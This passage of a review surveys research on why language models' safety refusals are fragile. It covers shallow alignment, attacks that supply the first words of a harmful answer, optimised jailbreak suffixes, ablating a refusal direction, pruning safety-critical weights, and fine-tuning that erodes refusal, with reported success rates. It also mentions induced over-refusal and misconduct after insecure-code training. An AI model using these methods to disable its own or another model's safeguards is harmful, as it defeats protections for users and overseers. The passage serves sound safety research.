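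Costa and Vicente propose that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct. They had models answer a moral questionnaire ten times as each of 100 different people. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o chose the most extreme ratings 73% of the time, up from 19%, and all four models tested became less consistent within each role. Training on secure code produced weaker versions of both effects, raising GPT-4o's extreme ratings to 48%, so fine-tuning in general causes much of the damage.

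On balance, the evidence favours the view that a model contains a set of overlapping characters over the view that fine-tuning erases its values. This should not reassure developers much. If pretraining supplies many characters and later training mainly selects one, that character may have detailed and consistent values while the selection remains easy to change. Conditional misalignment adds the possibility that training selects two characters in the same model, and that an ordinary detail of the prompt determines which one the user meets.

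## What measurements inside the models show

The persona experiments traced a change in a model's behaviour to its internal activity. Researchers have studied refusal in the same way, mostly to find out why a model answers some requests it should refuse. The model may fail to represent the harm in a request, or it may represent the harm but still not refuse. Both failures can produce the same answer, so researchers need measurements inside the model to tell them apart.

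### Layers, activations and interventions

The activations that represent each token pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama 3.1 8B. Every layer adds something to each token's list of numbers. Attention adds information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network inside the layer, adds the results of further processing:

output of the layer = input + attention + MLP

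Activations change with each prompt, but the weights stay the same unless someone trains or edits the model. After the last layer, the model converts the most recent token's activations into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, and then converts the scores into probabilities.

A classifier might detect harmful requests from a pattern in the activations that the rest of the network does not use to produce its answer. To test what affects the answers, researchers therefore add or remove a direction, copy activations from one model into another, or set some weights to zero, and check whether the answers change. If they do, the altered part affects the behaviour. Other parts may affect it too, and a strong intervention can put the model into states that no ordinary prompt would produce.

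### The first few tokens of an answer

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of shallow safety alignment. The researchers compared two safety-trained models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 7B, with their base versions, which had only been pretrained. They used 330 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused such requests. At every position in these answers, they measured how much the two versions of each model differed in their predictions of the next token.

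The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a request x and the answer tokens before position k, written y<k, it is

D(k) = Σ P_safe(t | x, y<k) × log [P_safe(t | x, y<k) / P_base(t | x, y<k)]

The sum runs over every possible next token t. Suppose there are only two tokens. If the safety-trained model gives them probabilities of 90% and 10% and the base model gives them 10% and 90%, the divergence is about 1.76. If the safety-trained model gives them 50% and 50% and the base model gives them 60% and 40%, the divergence is only about 0.02.

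For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was far higher at the first few tokens than later in the answer. Safety training made a harmful opening unlikely but hardly changed how the model would continue one. Some of the early divergence may be unrelated to safety, because chat training also changes how a model opens harmless answers.

Safety training that suppresses only the first token of a harmful answer leaves the model unprotected once something gets it past that token. The probability of the whole answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. Training can therefore bring the product close to zero by suppressing the first token alone, even if the rest would follow with near certainty.

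Qi and colleagues suggest that ordinary training encourages this shortcut. People who write example answers for training do not start helping with a crime and then refuse halfway through. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, and once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening to penalise.

Refusals also tend to begin the same way. Llama 2 7B Chat began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of the harmful requests. To test how well such an opening prevents harmful answers by itself, the researchers gave base models, which had no safety training, the first words of a refusal and let them continue. The table shows the share of answers that a GPT-4 judge rated harmful.

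| Opening supplied | Llama 2 7B base | Gemma 7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Pretraining text contains many refusals, and few of them go on to grant the request, so a model that predicts text well will usually complete a refusal it has started. A developer could therefore make a base model look almost safe by changing only the first few words of its responses.

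The opposite test gives the model the beginning of a harmful answer to continue. Llama 2 7B Chat gave no harmful answers to the plain requests, but it continued harmfully 42.1% of the time after five tokens of a harmful answer and 57.0% of the time after 40. Anyone who runs an open model can start its answer this way, and in 2024 Anthropic's interface for Claude also allowed this.

Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful examples for six weight updates also changed its predictions for the first tokens much more than its predictions for later ones. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

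### Two remedies for shallow safety alignment

Qi and colleagues then tried to extend the effect of safety training further into the answer. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 harmful requests paired with refusals. In about half of the training cases, the refusal came after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. They also trained the model on ordinary instructions paired with its own earlier answers, so that it would keep its other behaviour. The next table gives the attack success rate before and after this training.

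| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised suffix, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised suffix, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |

An optimised suffix is a string, usually meaningless to people, that an algorithm selects to defeat refusal when added to a request. After the new training, supplied openings rarely worked, as they closely resemble the training data, but suffixes still succeeded on nearly a fifth of the requests. The model's usefulness on ordinary instructions barely declined, with its win rate against an older OpenAI model falling from 51.8% to 49.5%.

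The deeper training also reduced the loss of refusal from benign fine-tuning, but harmful fine-tuning could still undo it. Wording still affects models that can recover in mid-answer. Klerings and colleagues found that a defence of this type only slightly narrowed the gap between commands and other grammatical forms.

The other remedy changes the fine-tuning procedure instead of the safety data. In ordinary fine-tuning, each token in a training answer pushes the model to make that token more probable. Qi and colleagues multiplied this push by a weight

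w_t = 2σ(β_t × [log P_start(y_t) − log P_now(y_t)])

Here σ(z) is again 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), P_start is the probability the model gave the token before fine-tuning, and P_now is the probability it gives now. At first the two are equal and w_t is 1. The weight shrinks as the token becomes more probable, and it shrinks faster when β_t is larger. The researchers set β_t at 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. If a token has become 2.7 times as probable as before, its weight is 0.24 with a β_t of 2 but 0.95 with a β_t of 0.1. The model can therefore learn new content freely while its opening words stay close to what they were.

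The table compares attack success rates after ordinary and constrained fine-tuning. The first three datasets repeat attacks from the 2023 study. The test requests for the secret-phrase model included the phrase.

| Training data | Llama 2, ordinary | Llama 2, constrained | Gemma 1.1, ordinary | Gemma 1.1, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Identity-changing examples | 79.5% | 8.1% | 83.6% | 9.1% |
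| Secret phrase | 90.9% | 10.9% | 82.3% | 1.9% |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

The models learned the benign tasks almost as well under the constraint. The largest drop was in mathematics, where Llama 2 solved 37.4% of the problems instead of 41.7%. Protecting five tokens was enough to preserve most refusals, which is good evidence that fine-tuning does its damage at those tokens. But the constraint only preserves a shallow behaviour, so there is no reason to expect the protected model to resist a supplied opening better than the original did. The constraint also helps only where a company controls the training.

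### A single direction that controls refusal

The first tokens of a model's answer depend on activations the model computed while reading the prompt. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) looks for the part of these activations that produces a refusal. It covers 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families.

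For each model, Arditi and colleagues subtracted the average activations on 128 harmless instructions from the average on 128 harmful ones. They did this at every layer and at each of the template tokens that follow the user's request, which gave many candidate directions. They then used separate prompts to choose the direction that best controlled refusal while changing little else. Aziz and colleagues later used the same subtraction for their harmfulness scores across languages.

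Removing the chosen direction from the activations at every layer made the models answer most of the 100 harmful test requests. Adding it at a single layer made them refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Removing refusal left the models' other abilities nearly intact. Llama 3 70B scored 79.8% on the MMLU knowledge test, down from 79.9%, and 90.8% on school mathematics, down from 91.2%. Scores fell consistently only on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where the largest model of each family lost 1 to 3.5 points. Some of its questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, which models often refuse to discuss, so the test may partly measure refusal itself.

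Results with the Llama 2 models suggest that one direction is not the whole mechanism. On 159 requests from the test set HarmBench, removing the direction from Llama 2 7B succeeded as an attack 79.9% of the time without a system prompt, but only 22.6% of the time with the model's default prompt, which contains safety instructions. For Llama 2 70B, the rates were 62.9% and 4.4%. Explicit instructions apparently still made these models respond safely without the direction. Qwen 7B showed no such drop, with rates of 74.8% without a system prompt and 79.2% with its default prompt. That default prompt is minimal, but Arditi and colleagues found signs that the content of the prompts does not fully explain the difference between the models.

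In the smallest model tested, Qwen 1.8B, harmful requests normally produced strong activity along the refusal direction, and adding a random suffix left it high. An optimised suffix of the same length reduced it to about the level of harmless requests. The attention components that contribute most to the direction had shifted attention from the request to the suffix. These measurements trace one attack from the prompt to the missing refusal, but they cover only one suffix and one model.

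The effect of the refusal direction is clearer than what it represents. Arditi and colleagues named it for its effect, and they note that it could represent harm or danger instead of refusal. Most harmful prompts in their data led to refusals and most harmless ones to answers, so averaging over the two groups mixes harmfulness with refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) instead compares prompts the model refused with prompts it answered. This ties the direction more closely to the decision to refuse, though refused prompts will still be more harmful on average.

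### More than one direction

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, dispute that refusal depends on only one direction. They searched for directions by optimisation instead of averaging activations. A direction counted if adding it made the model refuse harmless requests and removing it made the model answer harmful ones without changing its responses to harmless ones. They tested models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

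The search found whole regions of such directions, which the paper calls concept cones. A cone with N dimensions consists of every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N

where the b's are perpendicular directions, no λ is negative and at least one is above zero. With two dimensions, the cone is the quarter of a plane that lies between b₁ and b₂, and every direction inside it controls refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. As they added dimensions, a growing share of the directions worked poorly, and this happened sooner in the smaller Qwen models.

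Finding several refusal directions does not establish that they are separate mechanisms. Removing the direction (1, 0) from the activations (3, 4) leaves (0, 4), so the amount along the perpendicular direction (0, 1) is still 4. But a later layer may use the first number to compute the second, in which case the removal changes both. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one refusal direction weakened another in later layers, even though the two were perpendicular.

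They therefore set a stricter condition, counting two directions as independent if removing either does not change how strongly the activations point along the other at any layer. They found several directions that roughly met this condition and still affected refusal, though each new one had less effect than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together steadily raised the attack success rate, and removing four or more raised it above the rate from removing the original averaged direction. This suggests that the directions do not all reflect one mechanism, because removing extra ones should then have added little.

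An optimiser can also find directions that the model never uses on its own. To check for this, the researchers searched for prompt suffixes that suppressed one of the independent directions. These suffixes succeeded on 36% of harmful requests, so text in the prompt can affect at least that direction. However, the search for directions used the same target answers throughout, and the researchers had produced those answers by manipulating the original averaged direction. This may have limited how different the new directions could be.

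The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Arditi and colleagues showed that removing one well-chosen direction is enough to disable most refusals, but several mechanisms could still contribute to refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes the later findings as complicating the single-direction result. A developer who guarded only the averaged direction would leave others exposed.

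### Harm at one token, refusal at another

Neither study separates recognising harm from deciding to refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to do so by comparing two positions in the prompt: the last token of the user's request, and the last token of the chat template that follows it, just before the answer begins. At both positions, the model has already read the whole request.

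Removing the template tokens after the request reduced refusal of AdvBench requests from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2 7B, from 96.0% to 58.9% in Llama 3 8B and from 98.0% to 81.3% in Qwen2 7B. This fits the earlier finding by Jiang and colleagues that altered templates weaken refusal, and suggests that the models compute part of the refusal decision while processing those tokens.

Next came the prompts on which the models went wrong: harmful requests that they answered and harmless ones that they refused. If activations at some position reflect harm, a harmful request should resemble other harmful requests there even when the model answers it. If they reflect the decision, it should resemble the harmless requests that the model also answers. Zhao and colleagues measured this with

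s = cos(h, μ_refused harmful) − cos(h, μ_answered harmless)

Here h is the prompt's activation, and each μ is the average activation over prompts that the model handled correctly. The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. When s is positive, the prompt is closer to the harmful prompts that the model refused.

At the last token of the request, harmful requests that the model wrongly answered were mostly closer to the harmful group, and harmless requests that it wrongly refused were mostly closer to the harmless group. At the last template token, the pattern reversed, and requests were grouped by whether the model answered or refused them. The harmless requests came from XSTest, a test of over-refusal whose questions often contain alarming words, so the grouping at the earlier position probably reflects more than vocabulary.

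To test for a causal effect, the researchers appended a question asking whether the user's prompt could cause harm. For a harmless prompt, such as how to "kill" the lights in a room, the model should answer no. The models tended to answer yes when the researchers added the harmfulness direction, taken from the earlier position, but still tended to answer no when they added the refusal direction, taken from the later position. Adding either direction can make a model refuse an ordinary request, but their different effects on this question suggest that they don't carry the same information.

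This separation could resolve a disagreement about optimised suffixes. Arditi and colleagues found that such a suffix strongly suppressed the refusal direction, whereas an earlier study by Zou and colleagues (2023) found that suffixes hardly changed a model's representation of harm. These findings can both be right if an attack suppresses refusal without much changing the representation of harm. Zhao and colleagues report this pattern for some types of jailbreak, and also report that fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests had little effect on their representation of harm.

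A developer could use that representation as a warning signal. The researchers built a detector from it, Latent Guard, which performed about as well as Llama Guard 3 8B or better on the jailbreaks they tried. However, they tested only three models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and identified refusals by searching for stock phrases. They also drew the boundary between groups at s = 0 by default, and they acknowledge that the groups probably overlap.

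### Weights that matter mainly for refusal

Directions describe a model's state as it processes a prompt. The weights determine which states occur, and fine-tuning changes the weights. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) investigated how many weights refusal depends on in Llama 2 Chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. (The Wei who co-wrote *Jailbroken* is a different person.)

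One of their methods gives every weight W a score for its importance to a set of answers:

I(W) = average of |W × ∂L/∂W|

L is the loss, which is high when the model assigns the answers low probability, and ∂L/∂W is how fast the loss changes with the weight. The product of the weight and this rate estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. The researchers scored each weight once on refusals of harmful requests and once on ordinary instructions. The safety-critical weights are those that rank high for refusals but not for ordinary instructions.

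This left about 3% of the weights. A related analysis, which splits each layer's weight matrices into simpler components, left about 2.5% of the components. Removing either set raised the attack success rate from 0 to over 90%, while average accuracy on six ability tests fell only mildly. The researchers counted every answer without a refusal phrase as a success, so the 90% figure is a better measure of lost refusals than of usable harmful answers.

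Wei and colleagues found that freezing the critical 3% of weights protected refusal only against minor fine-tuning. They suggest that fine-tuning built new routes around the original mechanism. The small number of critical weights therefore cannot fully explain why fine-tuning destroys refusal so easily, and a company could not secure a model by freezing them.

It is also uncertain whether safety can be separated from a model's other abilities. A group of weights can be small and still overlap with those that ordinary learning needs to change. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025), a case study of fine-tuning, examines both weights and activations and rejects the idea of a separable linear subspace for safety. If that is right, protecting the directions that matter for refusal would also restrict useful learning. This need not contradict the 3% result, because Wei and colleagues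 deliberately excluded the weights most important to ordinary tasks, and refusal may depend on many of those weights too.

### Fisher information and the last layers

In September 2026, Guo and colleagues proposed that fine-tuning on harmless data damages refusal more than other abilities because a model's refusals are sensitive to small changes in its weights. In their experiments, fine-tuning on 100 benign examples from Alpaca raised one model's attack success rate from zero to as high as 85.7%. Examples from Dolly produced rates of 64.5% to 79.6%.

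They measured this with empirical Fisher information. For each of N prompts with a target answer, let g be the gradient of the answer's log-probability, the list of numbers that shows how this log-probability responds to a small change in each weight. Then

F = (1/N) × Σ g gᵀ

F is a table, or matrix, that records which combinations of weights matter. Its largest eigenvalue, which the paper calls sharpness, is the sensitivity along the most sensitive combination. Suppose a model has two weights and two prompts, with gradients (4, 1) and (4, −1). F then has eigenvalues 16 and 1. The first weight accounts for 16/17, or 94%, of the total sensitivity, so almost any harm from a small change would come through that weight.

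Guo and colleagues calculated F in each part of each layer, once for 100 harmful requests with refusals as the target and once for 100 science questions with the correct answers as the target. In Llama 3.1 8B as released, the largest eigenvalues made up 49.1% of the sum of the top 64 in each part for refusals and 27.1% for science. In the second-to-last layer, the shares were 71.8% and 22.3%. Refusal therefore depends on fewer combinations of weights, although another estimate in the paper gives a smaller contrast, with 8 important combinations for refusal and 11 for science.

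Extra safety training lowered the sharpness for refusals about a hundredfold in most layers. After fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, it fell further in the middle layers but rose by a factor of 11.2 in the last layer's MLP output. For science questions, sharpness there rose by a factor of only 1.2. Guo and colleagues conclude that safety training had built a path from the model's representation of harm to a refusal, and that fine-tuning disrupted the end of this path, near the output, which they call a failure of routing.

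Part of the rise may follow from the formula itself. When a model is almost certain to refuse, the gradient of the refusal's log-probability is close to zero, and so is F. Once fine-tuning makes refusals less certain, the gradients grow. The increased sharpness could therefore be a sign that the model has lost refusals rather than the cause of that loss. An 11.2-fold increase from a very low level may also leave the last layer less sharp than it was before the extra safety training.

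The first of two further experiments on activations used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the activations after every layer. This shows roughly what the model would output if it stopped at that layer. The researchers subtracted the highest score for any word that opens a compliant answer from the highest score for any word that opens a refusal, so a positive margin favours refusal. In the fine-tuned model, the score for refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but the score for compliant words rose earlier and ended higher.

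The second experiment was activation patching. The researchers ran the safe and the fine-tuned model on the same request, copied the activations after one layer from the safe model into the other, and measured how much of the difference in the margin this restored:

effect = (patched margin − fine-tuned margin) / (safe margin − fine-tuned margin)

If the fine-tuned margin were −4 and the safe margin were 6, a patch that raised the fine-tuned margin to 1 would have an effect of 0.5. The effect grew with depth, and patching the last layer restored 96.9% of the safe model's margin. The reverse patch made the safe model favour compliance.

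Guo and colleagues take this as evidence that the last layer causes the loss of refusal. But only the output step follows that layer, so copying its activations carries over almost the entire prediction and would restore most of the margin after nearly any kind of damage to earlier layers. The gradual rise with depth is more informative because it suggests that the two models diverge over many layers.

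The recovery experiments support the claim that something useful from the original safety training survives fine-tuning. Training on ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0% in models fine-tuned on 100 benign examples, and 50 safety examples did the same after fine-tuning on 5,000. Scores on ability tests mostly held steady, although one dropped by 10.6 points in one version of Llama. These tests are multiple-choice, so they cannot show whether the repaired models also refuse harmless requests. Using the same ten examples to train a model that had never learned to refuse would show how much of the recovery was new learning.

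Supplying the opening of a refusal, without any training, also cut the rate from 85.7% to 34.9% in the version of Llama with 256 extra safety examples and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with about 10,000. Guo and colleagues argue that the models must still have their safety knowledge, because a fixed phrase adds none. However, in 2024 the same method made base models with no safety training mostly safe, so the drop may show only that language models continue a refusal once they are given its opening.

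### Where the accounts agree and conflict

All these findings are compatible with a model that still represents harm when it fails to refuse. The direct evidence comes from Zhao and colleagues, who found that models still represented harm when they wrongly answered requests and after harmful fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues used the logit lens to measure a preference for refusal words, so their result is better evidence that a tendency to refuse survives than that recognition of harm does. The link between recognising harm and refusing looks weak in several places, because changes to a few opening tokens, a small number of directions or a small share of the weights can each break it.

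"Shallow" refers to the start of the answer in the work on answer position, and to the layers nearest the output in the Fisher study. A model could be shallow in one sense and not the other. The two senses overlap at the first token of the answer, where Guo and colleagues measured activations.

The accounts differ on which layers matter for refusal. Zhao and colleagues saw signs of it at the last template token from early layers onwards in Llama 3 and Qwen2, but only in later layers in Llama 2. Guo and colleagues place the failure at the very end. Both findings could hold if a signal forms early and loses its influence late, but the weakness in the last-layer patch leaves the location of the failure uncertain.

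Guo and colleagues also present routing as an alternative to conflicting gradients, though their experiments with selected examples could not rule out conflicting gradients. The two explanations may address different stages of the same event, since gradient conflict concerns which training examples push the weights in a harmful direction and routing concerns what breaks when the weights move.

### From small open models to frontier systems

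Most of these experiments used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. The experiments required access to weights and activations, which outsiders do not have for the leading commercial systems. Arditi and colleagues tested models of up to 72 billion parameters but warn that their result may not hold for larger or proprietary models. Developers can make such measurements on their own models, as OpenAI did when it searched GPT-4o for persona features. But that study examined misconduct after fine-tuning, not how the released model refuses.

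These findings may not apply to newer models. Qi and colleagues compared models that start answering at once. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before its answer, and whether it refuses could be determined anywhere in that text. Developers have also had time to train models against attacks that supply the first words of an answer. The 2024 results therefore do not establish whether safety behaviour in today's strongest models still depends on the first few words, and the Fisher results do not cover models whose safety training relied on large-scale reinforcement learning.

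The problem does not necessarily disappear in larger models. In *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*, Shi, Chen and Shen (2026) examined whether refusal depends on a single direction in an open-weight model with 320 billion parameters. They again found that most refusals could be disabled, except in a few categories of harm.

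## Theories of why safety behaviour gives way

Experiments on a few models cannot establish whether fragile refusals are a defect of those models or follow from how developers train language models in general. Several researchers have tried to answer this question with theory. The oldest argument concerns prompts, and most later ones concern further training. All rest on assumptions that may not hold for real models.

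### A mixture of well-behaved and ill-behaved text

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a mixture of two components. P₊ produces well-behaved text and P₋ produces ill-behaved text:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

The weight α is the ill-behaved component's share before the model has read a prompt. Safety training can make it very small. But a prompt is evidence about which component is at work, so it changes the weights. After a prompt s, the odds in favour of the ill-behaved component are

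odds = [α / (1 − α)] × [P₋(s) / P₊(s)]

Suppose α is 0.001, so the odds of the ill-behaved component start at 1 to 999. If each sentence of the prompt is about 1.65 times as probable under that component, each sentence adds about 0.5 to the natural log of the odds. Since ln 999 is about 6.9, the odds become even after 6.9 / 0.5, or about 14 sentences. After 20 sentences, the ill-behaved component has 96% of the weight. Reducing α to one in a million delays even odds only until about the 28th sentence.

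Wolf and colleagues score behaviour from −1 to +1 and assume that the ill-behaved component's average score never rises above some negative value γ. They prove that some prompt of length

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, where β is the least evidence that each sentence supplies. In the example, with ε = 0.1, this takes about 21 sentences. A system prompt with safety instructions lengthens the attack roughly in proportion to its own length. Sampling n answers and keeping the best one adds log n / β sentences, or about 9 when n is 100. The proof does not cover a safeguard classifier that can reject all n answers.

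The result depends mainly on the assumption that evidence keeps accumulating. Each further sentence drawn from the ill-behaved component must favour that component by at least β on average, however long the prompt already is, although a weaker version lets this amount shrink slowly. If the two components predicted the same text after enough context, a small α could stay small. The ill-behaved component must also remain ill-behaved after every possible prompt. A model can always be divided mathematically into a better and a worse part, but there is no guarantee that any division gives a part with both properties.

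Nobody can extract such components from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used Llama 2 13B Chat as the well-behaved component and a copy fine-tuned to be disagreeable as the other. The evidence distinguishing the two stayed at about 20 nats per sentence or more as the prompts grew. When Llama 2 13B Chat was given prompts written by the disagreeable copy, it became disagreeable after about three sentences, close to the theoretical estimate. This shows that context can quickly overcome a model's usual manner, but not that one model contains two separable parts, because two separately trained networks may remain easy to tell apart when the parts of a single network do not. The tests also measured expressed attitudes, not refusal of harmful requests.

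In the same tests, β was about five times as large for the safety-trained model as for the pretrained one. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour less likely but also easier to distinguish, which would undo some of the protection.

The mixture is an incomplete description of ordinary prompts. Under it, a model's own refusal should count as evidence for the well-behaved component and make later compliance less likely. GPT-5.6 Sol followed this pattern in the door-in-the-face experiment, but Claude Opus 5 answered more often after the larger request, even when it had refused that request. The past-tense results also fit poorly, because one short question about the past is little evidence of a bad character, yet it made GPT-4o far more likely to give an unsafe answer. Mismatched generalisation explains that result better. The theorem is only that a prompt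 of a certain length exists, so neither result refutes it.

### Alignment as a choice of style

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, according to which a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment teaches it which style or format to use with people.

As evidence, they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model, also called LIMA, on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without preference training. On 300 test prompts, human raters found its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time. Against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, the figure was 65%.

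LIMA provided much less evidence on safety. Thirteen of the training examples showed the model partly or fully rejecting a malicious or toxic request. The trained model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent, and it did worse when the intent was implicit. The few examples taught it to refuse some requests, but not reliably.

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that results like these show only that superficial methods can align a model to some degree, not how much of alignment is superficial. Other critics, including Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) and Lambert (2025), point to tasks on which models keep improving with far more training than the hypothesis seems to require.

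Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace the vague terms with a measurable quantity. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

C(T, δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that reaches score δ on T when given θ

The program may contain training examples, a small set of extra weights or a prompt, so different kinds of evidence for the hypothesis can be compared on one scale. Nobody can compute the minimum size, but the size of any program that works is an upper limit. Programs as small as 151 kilobytes adapted models of 3 to 32 billion parameters to perform strongly on some tasks. But models that had only been pretrained typically needed programs of megabytes to gigabytes to reach the best scores. Post-training reduced the size needed by several orders of magnitude. So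 pretraining makes the performance possible, and post-training makes it much easier to reach.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues applied their measure to mathematics, translation and instruction following. A test of safety would have to include harmless requests as well as harmful ones, because a program that opens every answer with a refusal is only a few bytes long and would do very well on harmful requests alone.

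The hypothesis better explains why models can learn to refuse with little training than why they easily lose that behaviour. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, training on 100 benign examples removed most refusals but did much less damage to a recently trained skill at answering science questions. Something besides the small amount of training must therefore make refusal unusually vulnerable.

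### The pull of the pretraining data

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, suggest that safety behaviour may give way because the two training datasets differ in size. They start from the fact that a model that predicts text well can also compress it, since probable tokens need shorter codes. They argue that a model with limited capacity must trade off how well it fits each dataset, and that the largest dataset matters most to the overall result.

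Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the alignment data and D₃ a small new dataset. As D₃ grows, the model compresses both older datasets less well, but not equally:

rate of loss on D₂ ≈ k × rate of loss on D₁, where k = |D₁| / |D₂|

If the pretraining data is 1,000 times as large as the alignment data, further fine-tuning worsens the model's fit to the alignment data about 1,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues call this elasticity and compare it to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

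The proof treats the model as an ideal compressor trained on all three datasets together, and it assumes a particular statistical distribution for the text. Real training happens in stages, and the pretraining data is usually absent during fine-tuning, so nothing directly rewards the model for continuing to fit it. The theorem therefore does not show how ordinary fine-tuning would produce the same pull.

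The experiments tested two predictions. The first, resistance, is that moving a model back towards its earlier state is easier than moving it forward. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models on each of three datasets, saving three successive checkpoints each time. They then trained earlier checkpoints on the answers of later ones, and vice versa. The training loss was lower going backward in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes only barely (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). The two directions used different answers as targets, so the gap could also arise if the earlier checkpoints' answers were easier to predict.

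The second prediction, rebound, is that a more thoroughly aligned model reverts faster. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) explains that deeper alignment takes the model further from its stable pretrained state, which creates a stronger restoring force. Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started out safer, but their safety declined faster and ended up lower. The decline then levelled off. The researchers found the same pattern when they trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones.

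These results fit the theory, but the second stage trained the models directly on the opposite behaviour. A model that learns to give unsafe answers from unsafe examples may just be learning the new data rather than reverting to its pretrained behaviour. Fine-tuning on benign data would be a stricter test. The rebound result also fits poorly with the theorem, in which a larger alignment dataset lowers k and should make alignment more stable.

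### Rebound and driving forces

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive a rebound without assuming any pull from pretraining. They define an alignment score as the probability that the model gives an acceptable answer, and calculate how one small step of fine-tuning changes it. The change depends on the sum of two forces. In the simplest version of the formula they are

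rebound = −p₊ Σ aᵢ² + p₋ Σ bᵢ²

drive = Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ) tᵢ

Here p₊ and p₋ are the model's probabilities of giving an acceptable and an unacceptable answer. For each possible next token i, aᵢ is its probability given that the answer will turn out acceptable, bᵢ is its probability given that the answer will turn out unacceptable, and tᵢ is its probability in the new training data.

Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 90% of the time, always with the same first token, and its harmful answers divide evenly among four other first tokens. The rebound is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.25 = −0.875. If the refusals also divided evenly among four first tokens, the rebound would be −0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.25 = −0.2. Refusals that all start the same way are therefore easier to undo. If the new data contains none of these first tokens, the drive is zero and the rebound alone lowers the refusal rate, which would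 explain how harmless data can weaken safety behaviour. Llama 2 7B Chat, which began nearly all its refusals with one of two phrases, is close to the first case.

The formula also predicts that earlier safety training still matters after a model has stopped refusing. The model's acceptable and unacceptable answers may remain more distinct than they were before safety training, so new safety examples have a stronger effect. Huang and colleagues report this faster recovery for safety, emergent misalignment and the tone of text. The remaining distinction would explain why ten examples restored refusal in the experiments by Guo and colleagues, and why 120 examples of secure code reversed most of GPT-4o's misconduct. A simple return to the pretrained state would not explain these results, because relearning should then take as long as the original learning.

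The derivation holds for small steps. It also assumes that training on one example changes the model's predictions on another by roughly the same amount throughout fine-tuning.

### Curvature that bends the path of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on an unrelated task often weakens a model's safety behaviour, and *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* attributes this to changes that a first-order calculation leaves out. The paper begins with why the harm is surprising. If safety depends on 1,000 directions in a model with a billion weights, a random update has only about a millionth of its squared length in those directions, so fine-tuning on an unrelated task should be almost harmless.

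The paper's explanation requires three conditions. Safety must depend strongly on a small set of directions in the weights, and the first fine-tuning step must almost entirely avoid those directions. The slope of the loss must also change during fine-tuning so that later steps turn towards them, a condition the paper calls curvature coupling.

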